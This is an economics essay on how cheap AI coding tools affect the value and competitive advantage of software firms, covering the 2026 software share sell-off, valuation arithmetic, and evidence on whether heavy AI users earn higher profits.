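An investor who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere would pay about $91 today for $100 due in a year, and about $39 for $100 due in ten years. A discounted-cash-flow valuation marks down each future year's cash this way and adds up the results.

Take a software firm that earns $100 million this year and pays all of it to its owners. Of this, $40 million is a normal 10 percent return on the $400 million they have invested, and the firm can earn that much indefinitely. The other $60 million is economic profit, which shrinks by a fraction λ each year as rivals catch up. If investors could earn a yearly return of r elsewhere, the firm's value in millions of dollars is

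40/r + 60/(r + λ).

The table uses an r of 10 percent.

| Yearly erosion (λ) | Profit this year ($ millions) | Profit ten years later ($ millions) | Value of the firm ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 76 | 800 |
| 10% | 100 | 61 | 700 |
| 20% | 100 | 46 | 600 |
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 500 |

If investors come to expect erosion of 20 percent a year instead of 5 percent, the firm loses a quarter of its value while this year's profit stays the same. At the 5 percent rate, more than half of its value comes from profits more than five years away. One good quarter is therefore weak evidence of what the shares are worth.

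### The fall of early 2026

On January 12, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an office version of Claude Code that can make spreadsheets and organise files. Software shares were already falling that month, according to The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022*. On Friday, January 30, Anthropic added eleven plugins that adapt Cowork to fields such as law, finance and marketing.

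The S&P 500 software and services index, which covers large American companies, fell nearly 4 percent the following Tuesday and another 0.73 percent on Wednesday. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) put the loss over six straight trading sessions at about $830 billion. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, and LegalZoom each fell more than 15 percent that Tuesday, Zahn (2026) reported in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*.

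The plugins can't explain the whole decline, because two of the six losing sessions came before their release. Salesforce's shares began falling much earlier. WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026) reported that they were down 28 percent for the year and about 45 percent over twelve months, which means they had lost about 24 percent before 2026 began.

Published losses differ mostly because they cover different companies and dates. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, followed the same index as Reuters for a couple of days longer. Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* measured the fall in IGV, a fund that holds American software shares, from its peak the previous September. Jose's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026) followed the S&P index to its lowest point in April. The figures for Indian IT companies come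 from Rajeswaran's *Foreign outflows from Indian IT stocks at 7-month high in February* (2026).

| Shares covered | Period | Fall | Value lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 software and services | January 28 to February 4 | – | about $830 billion | Reuters |
| S&P 500 software and services | January 28 to about February 6 | – | about $1 trillion | ACS |
| S&P 500 software and services | Late January to April low | over 26% | – | Jose |
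| IGV software fund | September 2025 to early February | 32% | about $2 trillion across the sector | Dubach |
| Nifty IT (ten Indian companies) | February | 19.5% | about $62.8 billion | Rajeswaran |

Fortune (2026) also reports a loss of over $2 trillion, but in little more than two weeks. Dubach's longer period is more plausible for a loss that large, since Reuters counted less than half as much over six trading sessions.

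These sums are declines in market value, not money that investors took out of the companies. Foreign investors sold $1.85 billion of Indian IT shares in February, but the companies' market value fell by 34 times as much, because the price at which some shares trade is used to value all of them.

### Why the shares fell

Investors had several reasons to sell, and most would affect share prices in the same way. Customers might demand lower prices, pay for fewer users, write their own software or move to new competitors. Growth might have been slowing anyway, or higher interest rates might have made distant profits less valuable.

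Interest rates are the easiest to rule out as the main cause. Raising r from 10 to 11 percent cuts the example firm's value by only 8 percent, and it would take a rise of about four percentage points to cut it by a quarter. A rise that large would hurt most other shares too. But in the year to February 6, the S&P 500 was flat while an index of North American software companies fell more than 20 percent, according to S&P Global. Reuters' *Indian shares trail regional peers on $68.6 billion IT rout* (2026) reported on February 25 that India's main index, the Nifty 50, had gained 0.4 percent that month.

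Vendors often charge a fixed amount per user, or "seat". If AI lets a client do the work of 100 people with 60, the vendor loses 40 percent of its revenue from that client without cutting its price. Julius Baer, a Swiss bank, argued that because agents can operate programs directly, they were making some seats obsolete. It also expected clients to build software instead of buying it, and large cloud companies to take business from smaller vendors. Jose attributes the sell-off mainly to the fear that companies would build their own applications.

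Shares in other kinds of business fell too, which per-seat pricing and customers building their own software don't explain. Indian IT firms mostly charge for work, and their clients were already demanding discounts. Fortune reports sharp declines in insurance and wealth management, as investors moved into mining, utilities and chemicals. Many investors seem to have feared that AI would do the work itself, regardless of what kind of firm had been selling it.

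*AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), a framework for assessing software companies, notes that a product can be hard to copy and still lose its customers to a different AI service. Coding agents make products easier to copy, while Cowork may make some of them unnecessary. Thomson Reuters has legal databases that a coding agent cannot reproduce, so the fall in its share price fits the fear that AI will replace its products better than the fear that competitors will copy them.

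Some investors also worried about Anthropic as a competitor. On February 24, it announced plugins developed with partners. Shares in several of those partners rose, including the data company FactSet and Salesforce, which owns Slack, according to Reuters' *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (2026). A partnership makes Anthropic less of a threat to these companies, but it doesn't stop their customers from building their own software.

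At first, companies with good prospects held up no better than others, which suggests that slowing growth was not the main cause. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that shares of Snowflake, which makes data-analysis software, fell 27 percent in six sessions, even though it had just signed a $200 million partnership with OpenAI and analysts considered it a likely winner from AI. Many investors seem to have sold software shares in the first week without distinguishing much between companies.

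*The Gross Margin Paradox* (Sharma, 2026) compared 135 subscription-software companies in 18 countries after the plugins came out. Their shares fell an average of 21.3 percentage points more than general market movements would predict. Losses on the first day depended mostly on how strongly a company's shares usually move with the market. Gross margin mattered most over five days, and debt over thirty.

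Sharma suggests that a high gross margin, which investors usually take as a sign of a moat, may instead mean that a company's value depends on software that AI can reproduce. But companies with more economic profit also lose more value when erosion rises. If only $20 million of the example firm's $100 million were economic profit, the rise in erosion from 5 to 20 percent would cut its value by 7 percent instead of 25. However, gross margin is only a rough guide to economic profit.

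A single event is also limited evidence, since the same other news could have moved the shares of all 135 companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of leading AI models. Over the three trading days around a release, shares that usually move most with AI returned about 1.1 percentage points more than those that move least, after adjusting for the market. Around 36 releases by other providers, the difference was 0.3 points. A pattern across many releases is less likely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show whether investors expected lower prices, fewer seats or new competitors.

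### Can AI ruin software firms and AI investors at once?

Shares in AI chip makers fell along with software shares. On February 3, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya objected that investors seemed to expect AI spending to earn poor returns and collapse, but also expected AI to become so useful that existing software would be obsolete. "Both outcomes cannot occur at once," his team wrote, in a note that Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *The tech stock free fall doesn’t make any sense, BofA says*.

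They can, if customers receive the gains. Suppose customers pay software firms $50 billion a year for work that costs those firms $30 billion, and AI companies spend $50 billion on data centres that last five years and can do the same work for $5 billion a year in running costs. The AI companies would have to charge about $18 billion a year to earn a 10 percent return.

Once the data centres exist, however, any price above $5 billion is better than leaving them idle. Suppose competition brings the price down to $10 billion. The AI companies then have $5 billion a year left after running costs and recover only half of what they spent. The software firms can't match that price, so they lose the work and their $20 billion of profit. Customers save $40 billion a year, while investors in both the AI companies and the software firms lose money.

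Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, lost 35.1 percent of its market value around the release of a rival's model, Kimi K3, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The drop suggests that progress in AI can hurt the owners of an AI company, although the study cautions that there was a lot of other news at the time.

Arya's view of conditions in 2026 was better supported. A price war like the one in the example requires spare capacity, and his team noted that shortages of power, land and components were limiting how much anyone could build. AI suppliers were still short of computing capacity in the autumn.

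Lichtenberg points out that investors can also lower both sets of share prices because they don't know what will happen. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI spending fails, which would halve the value of chip shares, and a 30 percent chance that AI ruins software firms, which would halve the value of software shares. Each group of shares should then fall by 15 percent, even if the two outcomes can't happen together.

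Chip investors who ignored the panic did very well for eight months. The Philadelphia semiconductor index was up 87.5 percent for the year on October 6. Reuters' *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (2026) reports that chip shares then fell heavily, with a double-digit drop at one point on November 5. The Arabic-language Financial Times article *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026) reports that the chip and software groups within the S&P 500 were both slightly down for the year by late November. The fall in chip shares doesn't show that customers had taken the gains from AI, since chip investors were also worried that politicians would restrict data centres after the American midterm elections.

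### The alchemist fallacy

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) used the term "alchemist fallacy" for the mistake of valuing an innovation as if its product would stay scarce. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold might expect to become immensely rich. But if he made enough of it, or others learned the method, gold would soon be as cheap as any other common material, as Buteau explains in a summary.

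The first booking-software firm to use coding agents saved $20,000 a year. An investor who assumed the firm would keep that saving forever, and discounted it at 10 percent, would add $200,000 to the firm's value. But the firm earned only $15,000 from the saving before its rivals caught up. An investor who made the same mistake with all ten firms would overvalue them by almost $2 million. The savings would continue every year, but the firms' customers would receive them.

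Nordhaus estimates that innovators capture 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations, which suggests that overestimating their share can be very expensive for investors. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER digest of his research, says investors may have made this mistake with internet companies in the late 1990s, and that it may have contributed to the technology bubble.

In February 2026, Bank of America analysts raised a similar concern about technology companies, according to Fortune. They warned that optimistic profit forecasts assumed AI would add new earnings without "cannibalizing" existing ones. A forecast that adds up the savings each software firm expects from AI, but leaves prices unchanged, will overstate profits if competition forces firms to pass those savings on to customers.

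Investors can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that profits will disappear at once. Gold would lose its value quickly because bars are interchangeable, but a company may need years to replace its customer database. Freshworks was still raising renewal prices in May. In the example, a firm whose economic profit shrinks by 20 percent a year is still worth $200 million more than its owners invested.

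### Recovery for some

The S&P software index rose more from July to September than in any quarter since the spring of 2020. Jose reports that on October 6 it was up 5 percent for the year and at its highest since November 2025. It had recovered its whole loss of 26 percent, so it must have gained at least 35 percent since its low in April. In August, Henriques (2026) called the sell-off a misguided panic in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*.

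Higher profit forecasts explain only part of the recovery. At the end of March, analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow by 13.8 percent in 2026. By October they expected 20.6 percent, which raises expected 2026 earnings by about 6 percent, far less than the rise in share prices. Most of the recovery must have come from more optimistic views of later years, or from investors accepting a lower return. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that extra data-centre capacity could make AI coding a bigger threat in the second half of 2027.

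By late November, investors were separating software companies much more sharply than they had in February.

| Company | Main business | Share price, 2026 to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | +89% |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | +72% |
| Salesforce | Customer databases | down more than 30% |
| Adobe | Design software | down more than 30% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | −58% |

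All of these companies can buy coding agents. The security companies have gained because AI has made break-ins and leaks a bigger worry, so customers want more protection. Herbert also reports that large customer bases and private data had reassured investors about some companies. The split is therefore better evidence of demand for different products than of which companies use coding agents best.

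Indian IT shares fell for longer. At mid-year they were heading for their worst performance in 18 years, according to Business Today's *IT stocks set for worst performance in 18 years* (2026). Revenue at the largest companies was growing slowly, but their margins had held steady.

Dugar reported for Reuters that the Indian IT index rose as much as 5.2 percent on September 15, after AI executives called for slower development of the technology. Even with that day's gains, the index was down about 21 percent for the year. The rise on news that AI might advance more slowly suggests that fear of AI had been holding these shares down.

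The index then rose 18.06 percent in October, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3 percent (EconoTimes, *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026*, 2026). In early December, Indian IT shares still moved in the opposite direction to AI shares on some days. They fell on December 1 as AI shares recovered, and rose on December 4 as Nasdaq futures dropped (Moneycontrol Hindi, *IT Stock*, 2026; Business Today, *Nasdaq futures tumble! Will domestic IT stocks gain?*, 2026). Some investors apparently use Indian IT shares to bet against AI.

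### When a company announces a productivity gain

If investors thought competitors couldn't match Salesforce's large gains in engineering productivity, news of those gains should raise Salesforce's share price and lower its competitors'. If they expected competitors to match the gains, the news should do little for Salesforce's shares.

Salesforce's shares were down 28 percent for the year in February and more than 30 percent in late November. In between, the company reported its engineers' productivity gains, and Jose credits its strong earnings with helping the whole sector recover. The flat share price fits the idea that investors expected rivals to catch up. But a lot else happened in those nine months, and a better test would be to examine share prices in the days around many such announcements.

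One company's praise for AI's productivity can also lower the value of other companies. On February 2, Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, argued on an earnings call that AI had become so good at writing and managing business software that many vendors risked becoming irrelevant. Software companies including Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow lost $300 billion in market value in the sell-off that followed, according to Lichtenberg.

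Bad news from one company can also lower its competitors' share prices. RTTNews' *Indian Shares Decline As IT Stocks Slump On AI-led Disruption Worries* reported that Indian IT shares fell sharply in June after Accenture cut its forecast for the year. If investors had thought Accenture was losing work to its Indian competitors, those companies' shares should have risen.

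## Which firms can still gain a lasting advantage from AI?

Palo Alto Networks and Adobe can buy the same coding agents, yet investors expect very different profits from the two companies. A firm may be able to keep the gain from a widely available tool if it combines the tool with something no other firm has. Even Jay Barney, who expects AI to give no firm a lasting edge, accepts part of this argument.

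In 2024 Barney and Martin Reeves, the chairman of the BCG Henderson Institute, wrote that generative AI is more likely to remove a competitive advantage than to create one. Their one exception was that AI may make a firm's existing advantage more valuable if rivals cannot use AI to replicate it.

But cheap code can also make an advantage less valuable without helping anyone copy it. Suppose one firm in the scheduling market has a trusted name, and customers will pay it $10 a year more than they pay its rivals. New firms keep entering until ordinary firms make no economic profit. Apart from rounding to a whole number of firms, the trusted firm's yearly profit in thousands of dollars is then

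(√F + d)² − F = d² + 2d√F,

where d is its advantage in dollars per customer and F is the fixed cost of a product in thousands of dollars. With a fixed cost of $900,000, the firm earns $700,000 a year. Once coding agents cut the fixed cost to $400,000, it earns only $500,000, although customers trust it as much as before. Cheaper products bring in more competitors, and the firm's customers fall from 40,000 to 30,000.

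To come out ahead, the firm has to raise its advantage above about $13 per customer. If it uses AI to double the advantage to $20, it earns $1.2 million a year.

### The owner of the scarce part

The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973, and its inventor later shared a Nobel Prize. Within six years EMI had lost the lead in the market, and by the eighth year it had left the business. David Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, explains that hospitals needed training and servicing to use such a sophisticated machine, and EMI was slow to realise this. General Electric and another company, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and could provide both. They copied the scanner's essential features and overtook EMI. (New federal controls on large hospital purchases also shrank the market in 1977, which made things worse for EMI.)

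Teece first set out the general argument in *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986). An innovation makes money only in combination with other things, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support. If rivals can easily copy the innovation, they compete away the profit on it. But if one of the other things is scarce, its owner can charge everyone who needs it or use it to outcompete them, and in the extreme case could take the whole profit. A factory that can make any running shoe gives its owner no such power, because many other factories can do the same.

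Coding agents are easy to get, so by this reasoning the profit goes to firms with scarce complements. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) applied the idea to free AI techniques and concluded that a firm needs good data and a distinct product to profit from them. A laboratory's unreleased model is also scarce, but ordinary software firms need some other scarce complement.

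### Private data

A firm with private data can offer predictions or recommendations that its rivals can't match, and each new customer adds to the data. *From AI table stakes to AI advantage* (Diedrich, Williams and colleagues, 2026), an article by the consultancy McKinsey, uses Amazon as an example. Amazon records what people search for, look at and buy, and uses this to choose which advertisements to show them. Its advertising revenue reached $68 billion in 2025. The data doesn't account for all of that revenue, since advertisers also pay to reach people who are about to buy something.

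Cheaper software development makes data such as Amazon's purchase records more valuable. Amazon can build more products with its records, and a rival cannot use a coding agent to recreate years of purchases. But a rival may not need all of that data. If a tenth of it is enough to make recommendations that are almost as good, the rest gives Amazon very little protection from competitors.

Many software firms are in a weaker position because the most useful data they hold belongs to their customers. Diedrich and colleagues advise buyers of AI systems to negotiate, before signing, the right to take their data with them if they leave. A vendor that agrees has little protection from competitors, even though its product is built on private data.

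### Distribution and brand

Royal Crown was the first company to sell canned cola and diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately, and Royal Crown got no significant advantage from either. Personal computer makers had a similar problem in the 1980s, when there were far more brands than shops had room to stock. Teece quotes an industry participant who said, "The point of distribution is where the profit and the power are".

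Coding agents are now increasing the supply of software in the same way. The number of new iPhone apps has at least doubled, but people don't seem to be using many more apps. Cheap code makes distribution more valuable, because a firm that already has customers' attention, or a sales force that visits them, can copy a newcomer's best feature and sell it widely before the newcomer becomes known.

John Deere sells AI through a sales network that software companies would find very hard to build. Its See & Spray system uses cameras to find weeds and sprays only those. A competitor could probably write similar software, but it would also need machines in the fields and dealers to repair them.

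But AI can also replace the distributor. Brokers and other third parties handle more than 85 percent of commercial insurance sales. NEXT Insurance lets a café owner get a quote and buy cover in about ten minutes without a broker, and more than 600,000 small businesses use it. Diedrich and colleagues expect a similar change when people book services through ChatGPT or Claude. The assistant's owner would gain the customer relationship and the profit from distribution, and the company providing the service would become easy to replace.

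### Switching costs

Microsoft's Dragon Copilot listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the notes inside Epic, a hospital medical records system. More than 150 hospitals that use Epic have installed Dragon Copilot, and doctors spend about half as much time on paperwork. To replace it, a hospital would have to rebuild the connections to its records, retrain its doctors and put up with slower work in the meantime.

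Cheap code weakens this kind of advantage because coding agents can do much of the work of switching vendors. Salesforce used them to transfer 33 connections between programs in 13 days, a job it had estimated at 231 person-days. At $15,000 a month per developer and 21 working days a month, the original estimate comes to $165,000. If five people worked on the job for all 13 days, the work with agents cost about $46,000. A vendor whose customers faced such a move could once have charged up to $165,000 more than a competitor, but could now charge only about $46,000 more.

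AI coding tools don't reduce the cost of retraining staff when a company switches software, or the risk of something going wrong on the first day. Vendors of systems that thousands of people use every day therefore keep more protection from competitors than vendors whose product mostly passes data between other programs.

Customers can also avoid becoming dependent on a vendor. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. In healthcare, 39 percent said their organisation had built some software with coding agents instead of buying it, second only to technology at 41 percent. The healthcare figure comes from only 47 respondents. It also covers new purchases, so it doesn't show that hospitals are leaving systems they already rely on.

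### Network effects

A product has network effects if each new user makes it more valuable to the others. For example, more people carry a payment card when more shops accept it, which leads still more shops to accept it. Diedrich and colleagues point out that AI can strengthen a card network by matching discounts to the customers most likely to use them, which attracts more shops.

Coding agents make it cheaper to copy a network's software, but attracting users has always been harder. A new marketplace, for example, needs buyers and sellers at the same time, and neither group wants to join first. AI can help by writing product listings and immediately showing each new user something relevant, as TikTok does with videos, but a marketplace full of generated listings still has to attract buyers.

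AI agents that shop for people may threaten online marketplaces more than copied software does. A person who sells a bicycle wants the site with the most buyers, and buyers prefer the site with the most bicycles. If every buyer's agent searches 20 sites at once, the seller can list on whichever site charges least. A large marketplace's advantage would then be harder to defend, even if nobody copied its software. Most software firms can't get much help from network effects anyway, because a company gains little when another company uses the same scheduling program.

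### Regulation and trust

Suppose a regulator had licensed only three firms to sell scheduling software. Before coding agents, the licences would have added nothing to the firms' profits, because the market had room for only three firms anyway. After coding agents cut both kinds of cost, the licences would protect a profit of $1.2 million a year for each firm. Cheap code makes a legal barrier more valuable because more firms would otherwise enter. But the licences would give none of the three firms an advantage over the other two.

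*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) suggests that introducing AI devices raised profit margins at large companies in this regulated industry, but provides no such evidence for small ones. The study's explanation is that large companies may be better placed to profit from a distinctive product. The results for margins are weaker than those for productivity, and they concern AI inside products, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of coding tools.

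AI coding tools strengthen the position of firms that customers already trust. If anyone can produce a payroll program in a week, a business has more reason to choose a supplier that has paid people correctly for ten years. But the tools also make it easier for that supplier to release something that destroys its customers' trust. De Havilland put the first passenger jet, the Comet, into service several years before Boeing's 707 began carrying passengers. According to Teece, the design had both technical and commercial flaws, and the damage to De Havilland's reputation helped keep it from recovering. A trusted software firm takes a similar risk if it lets agents release changes faster than people can check them.

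### Organisational skill

Carr's critics thought that skill in using a common technology could still be scarce. An experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production*, supports them. Researchers told some of the startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the others, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for labour did not change.

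This is strong evidence that knowing where to use AI matters. It is much weaker evidence for a lasting advantage, because the researchers supplied only information, which competitors can also get. The largest revenue gains were among startups at or above the 90th percentile. The results don't show how much of the revenue remained as profit.

Firms may find it harder to copy knowledge that a competitor has built into its own systems. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains from AI to organisation capital, the durable knowledge a firm gains through experience and that is useful mainly to that firm. According to a summary by ITIF, a technology think tank, firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had 7.5 percentage points more productivity growth over the six years to 2024.

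A competitor would need years to build the same thing, because the gains arrive gradually. But Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* reports that the gains were especially strong at firms that began with less organisation capital. If that continues, AI will help firms that are behind catch up.

Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026), in *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, expect the advantage from AI to last because it depends on a combination of habits, leadership and unwritten knowledge. They do not test this theory. McKinsey's analysis of an earlier technology, mobile banking, found mixed results. Banks got more of their customers to use mobile apps between 2018 and 2022, but the leading banks did not pull further ahead of the rest. The gap did widen where banks had rebuilt the whole process of dealing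 with a customer, which is work that McKinsey sells advice on.

For now, better coding agents make organisational skill more valuable, because a firm that manages them well gains more from each improvement. But firms no longer need some of that skill once suppliers build it into their products.

### Always a few months ahead

A firm may keep an advantage even if rivals can copy everything it makes, as long as it is always first with something new. Suppose one of the ten booking-software firms adds a feature each year that is worth $20 a year to each of its 1,000 customers, and rivals need nine months to copy it. The firm can charge $20 a year more during those nine months and earn an extra $15,000. If it does this every year, the gains have a present value of about $150,000 at a 10 percent discount rate, before development costs.

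The firm's yearly income from being ahead is

features per year × years needed to copy one × value per customer × number of customers.

If coding agents double everyone's speed, the firm adds two features a year and rivals copy each in four and a half months. Its income from being ahead is still $15,000. Agents raise that income only if they speed up the firm's own inventions more than rivals' copying. The Cloudflare rebuild of Next.js suggests that agents may speed up copying more. If rivals needed just one month to copy each feature, two features a year would bring in only about $3,300.

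Rivals can also cancel the gain by adding equally valuable features just as often. The firms are then competing like the two sellers of AI legal assistants, whose customers got a better product at the old price.

Speed gives a firm a lasting advantage only if rivals cannot copy whatever makes it fast. Diedrich and colleagues cite a 2020 McKinsey study in which companies in the top quarter for software development speed had four to five times the revenue growth of those in the bottom quarter. But successful companies can afford better developers, so speed may not have caused the growth. Diedrich and colleagues also report that agents are helping some teams cut their development cycles from two weeks to 24 hours. If most companies manage this, a fast cycle will no longer give any of them an advantage.

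AI laboratories are the clearest example of firms that benefit from a series of short leads. Nicolas calculates that closed models on OpenRouter cost 4.3 times as much per token as open-weight models in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October, even though open-weight models kept catching up with individual closed ones. The absolute price difference, however, fell from 93 cents to 44 cents per million tokens. The laboratories also spend heavily to train each new leading model, so higher prices do not necessarily mean higher profits.

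### Do heavy users of AI earn more?

If these advantages were common, some heavy users of AI should already be more profitable than their competitors. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the accounts of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. They had an AI model, GPT-5-mini, score the paragraphs about AI in each company's annual report from 1 to 5. A 1 means the report gives no evidence that the company uses AI, a 3 means it uses AI in particular products or processes, and a 5 means AI is central to its strategy and financial performance. In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5.

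The table gives the difference in net profit margin, in percentage points, between companies at each score and those that scored 1.

| AI score | Other companies, no controls | Other companies, firm and year controls | Other companies, firm and sector-year controls | Technology companies, firm and year controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −1.6 | +2.8 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −2.7 | −1.7 | +2.7 |
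| 4 | +2.7 | +2.4 | +3.2 | +4.3 |
| 5 | −2.9 | +12.6 | +15.0 | +5.0 |

Without controls, companies outside technology that scored 5 had slightly lower margins than those that scored 1, though the difference could be due to chance. Firm controls remove fixed differences between companies by comparing each company with itself at other times. With these controls, margins were about 2 to 3 points lower at scores of 2 and 3 and 12.6 points higher at a score of 5. Comparing companies with others in the same sector and year raises the last figure to 15.0.

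Among technology companies, which include the makers of most commercial software, the relation is much weaker. Yu and colleagues call the 5-point gain at the top score significant, but it shrinks to 2.6 points in comparisons of companies within the same sector and year. They suggest that competition and heavy spending on AI may hold down technology companies' margins, as the claim predicts.

It is hard to believe that AI alone caused the 12.6-point difference in margin. The average margin in the sample was 12 percent, so AI would have to roughly double it. Only 19 companies outside technology reached a score of 5, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 points. Revenue per employee did not rise with the score.

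Profit may also lead to adoption. A company having a good few years has more money to spend on AI, and one that expects to gain from AI has more reason to adopt it. Firm controls can't rule this out, because they remove only the differences between firms that stay the same over time. The scores also depend partly on results, since a 5 requires AI to be central to financial performance. A company whose AI projects are paying off is therefore more likely to get a 5 than one whose equally large projects are failing. Yu and colleagues warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

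Individual companies don't fit the pattern well. Apple, one of the most profitable companies in the world, scored 1 in all ten years. Adobe has scored 5 every year since 2017, but its shares still fell in 2026.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before, while 80 percent said it made them personally more productive. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that more than 80 percent of firms had seen no effect on productivity or employment in three years.

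Even the 37 percent may not be earning more than they did before AI. When all three scheduling firms had the tools, each earned $1.5 million a year more than it would have earned without them. Each could truthfully report that AI had added to its profit, but $800,000 of that was a loss the firm had avoided by having the tools, and new competitors could remove the other $700,000.

About 6 percent of McKinsey's respondents said AI was responsible for at least 5 percent of their firm's operating profit and had brought significant value. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how people work, compared with a quarter of the others. That fits the argument about organisational skill, but the group contains only 92 people, and McKinsey chose them by their results. Successful companies may just find it easier to reorganise. The survey also doesn't show whether the same companies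 were in the group a year earlier, as we would expect if their advantage lasts.

### Studies that try to isolate the effect

Economists compare companies that adopted AI with similar companies that did not, to separate the effect of AI from the adopters' earlier success. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) used transcripts of calls with investors to find listed companies around the world that kept reporting AI use. It matched 1,296 of them with non-adopters of similar size, growth and profitability in the same sector. Over the whole period, adoption had no clear effect on operating margins (measured before depreciation).

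After ChatGPT appeared, adopters' margins were about 2.2 points higher, but this result falls just short of statistical significance. Their margins had also begun to differ from the paired companies' margins before they adopted AI, so something other than AI may explain the gap.

Using data from 2017 and 2021, before coding agents existed, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that AI reduced American manufacturers' productivity and profitability in the short run, especially at older businesses, and that the gains came later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. The early loss could protect firms that have already been through it, since rivals would have to take the same loss before catching up. It would protect them less if latecomers could learn from their mistakes, as the startups in the experiment learned from other firms' methods.

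*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of 809 American financial institutions, estimates that adopting generative AI cut the average adopter's return on equity by 4.28 percentage points, or about $43 million a year for a bank with $1 billion of equity. A simple comparison with other banks would make AI look profitable, because the banks that adopted it were high performers. The cost of introducing AI can't easily explain such a large drop, and other changes at the same banks may account for part of it.
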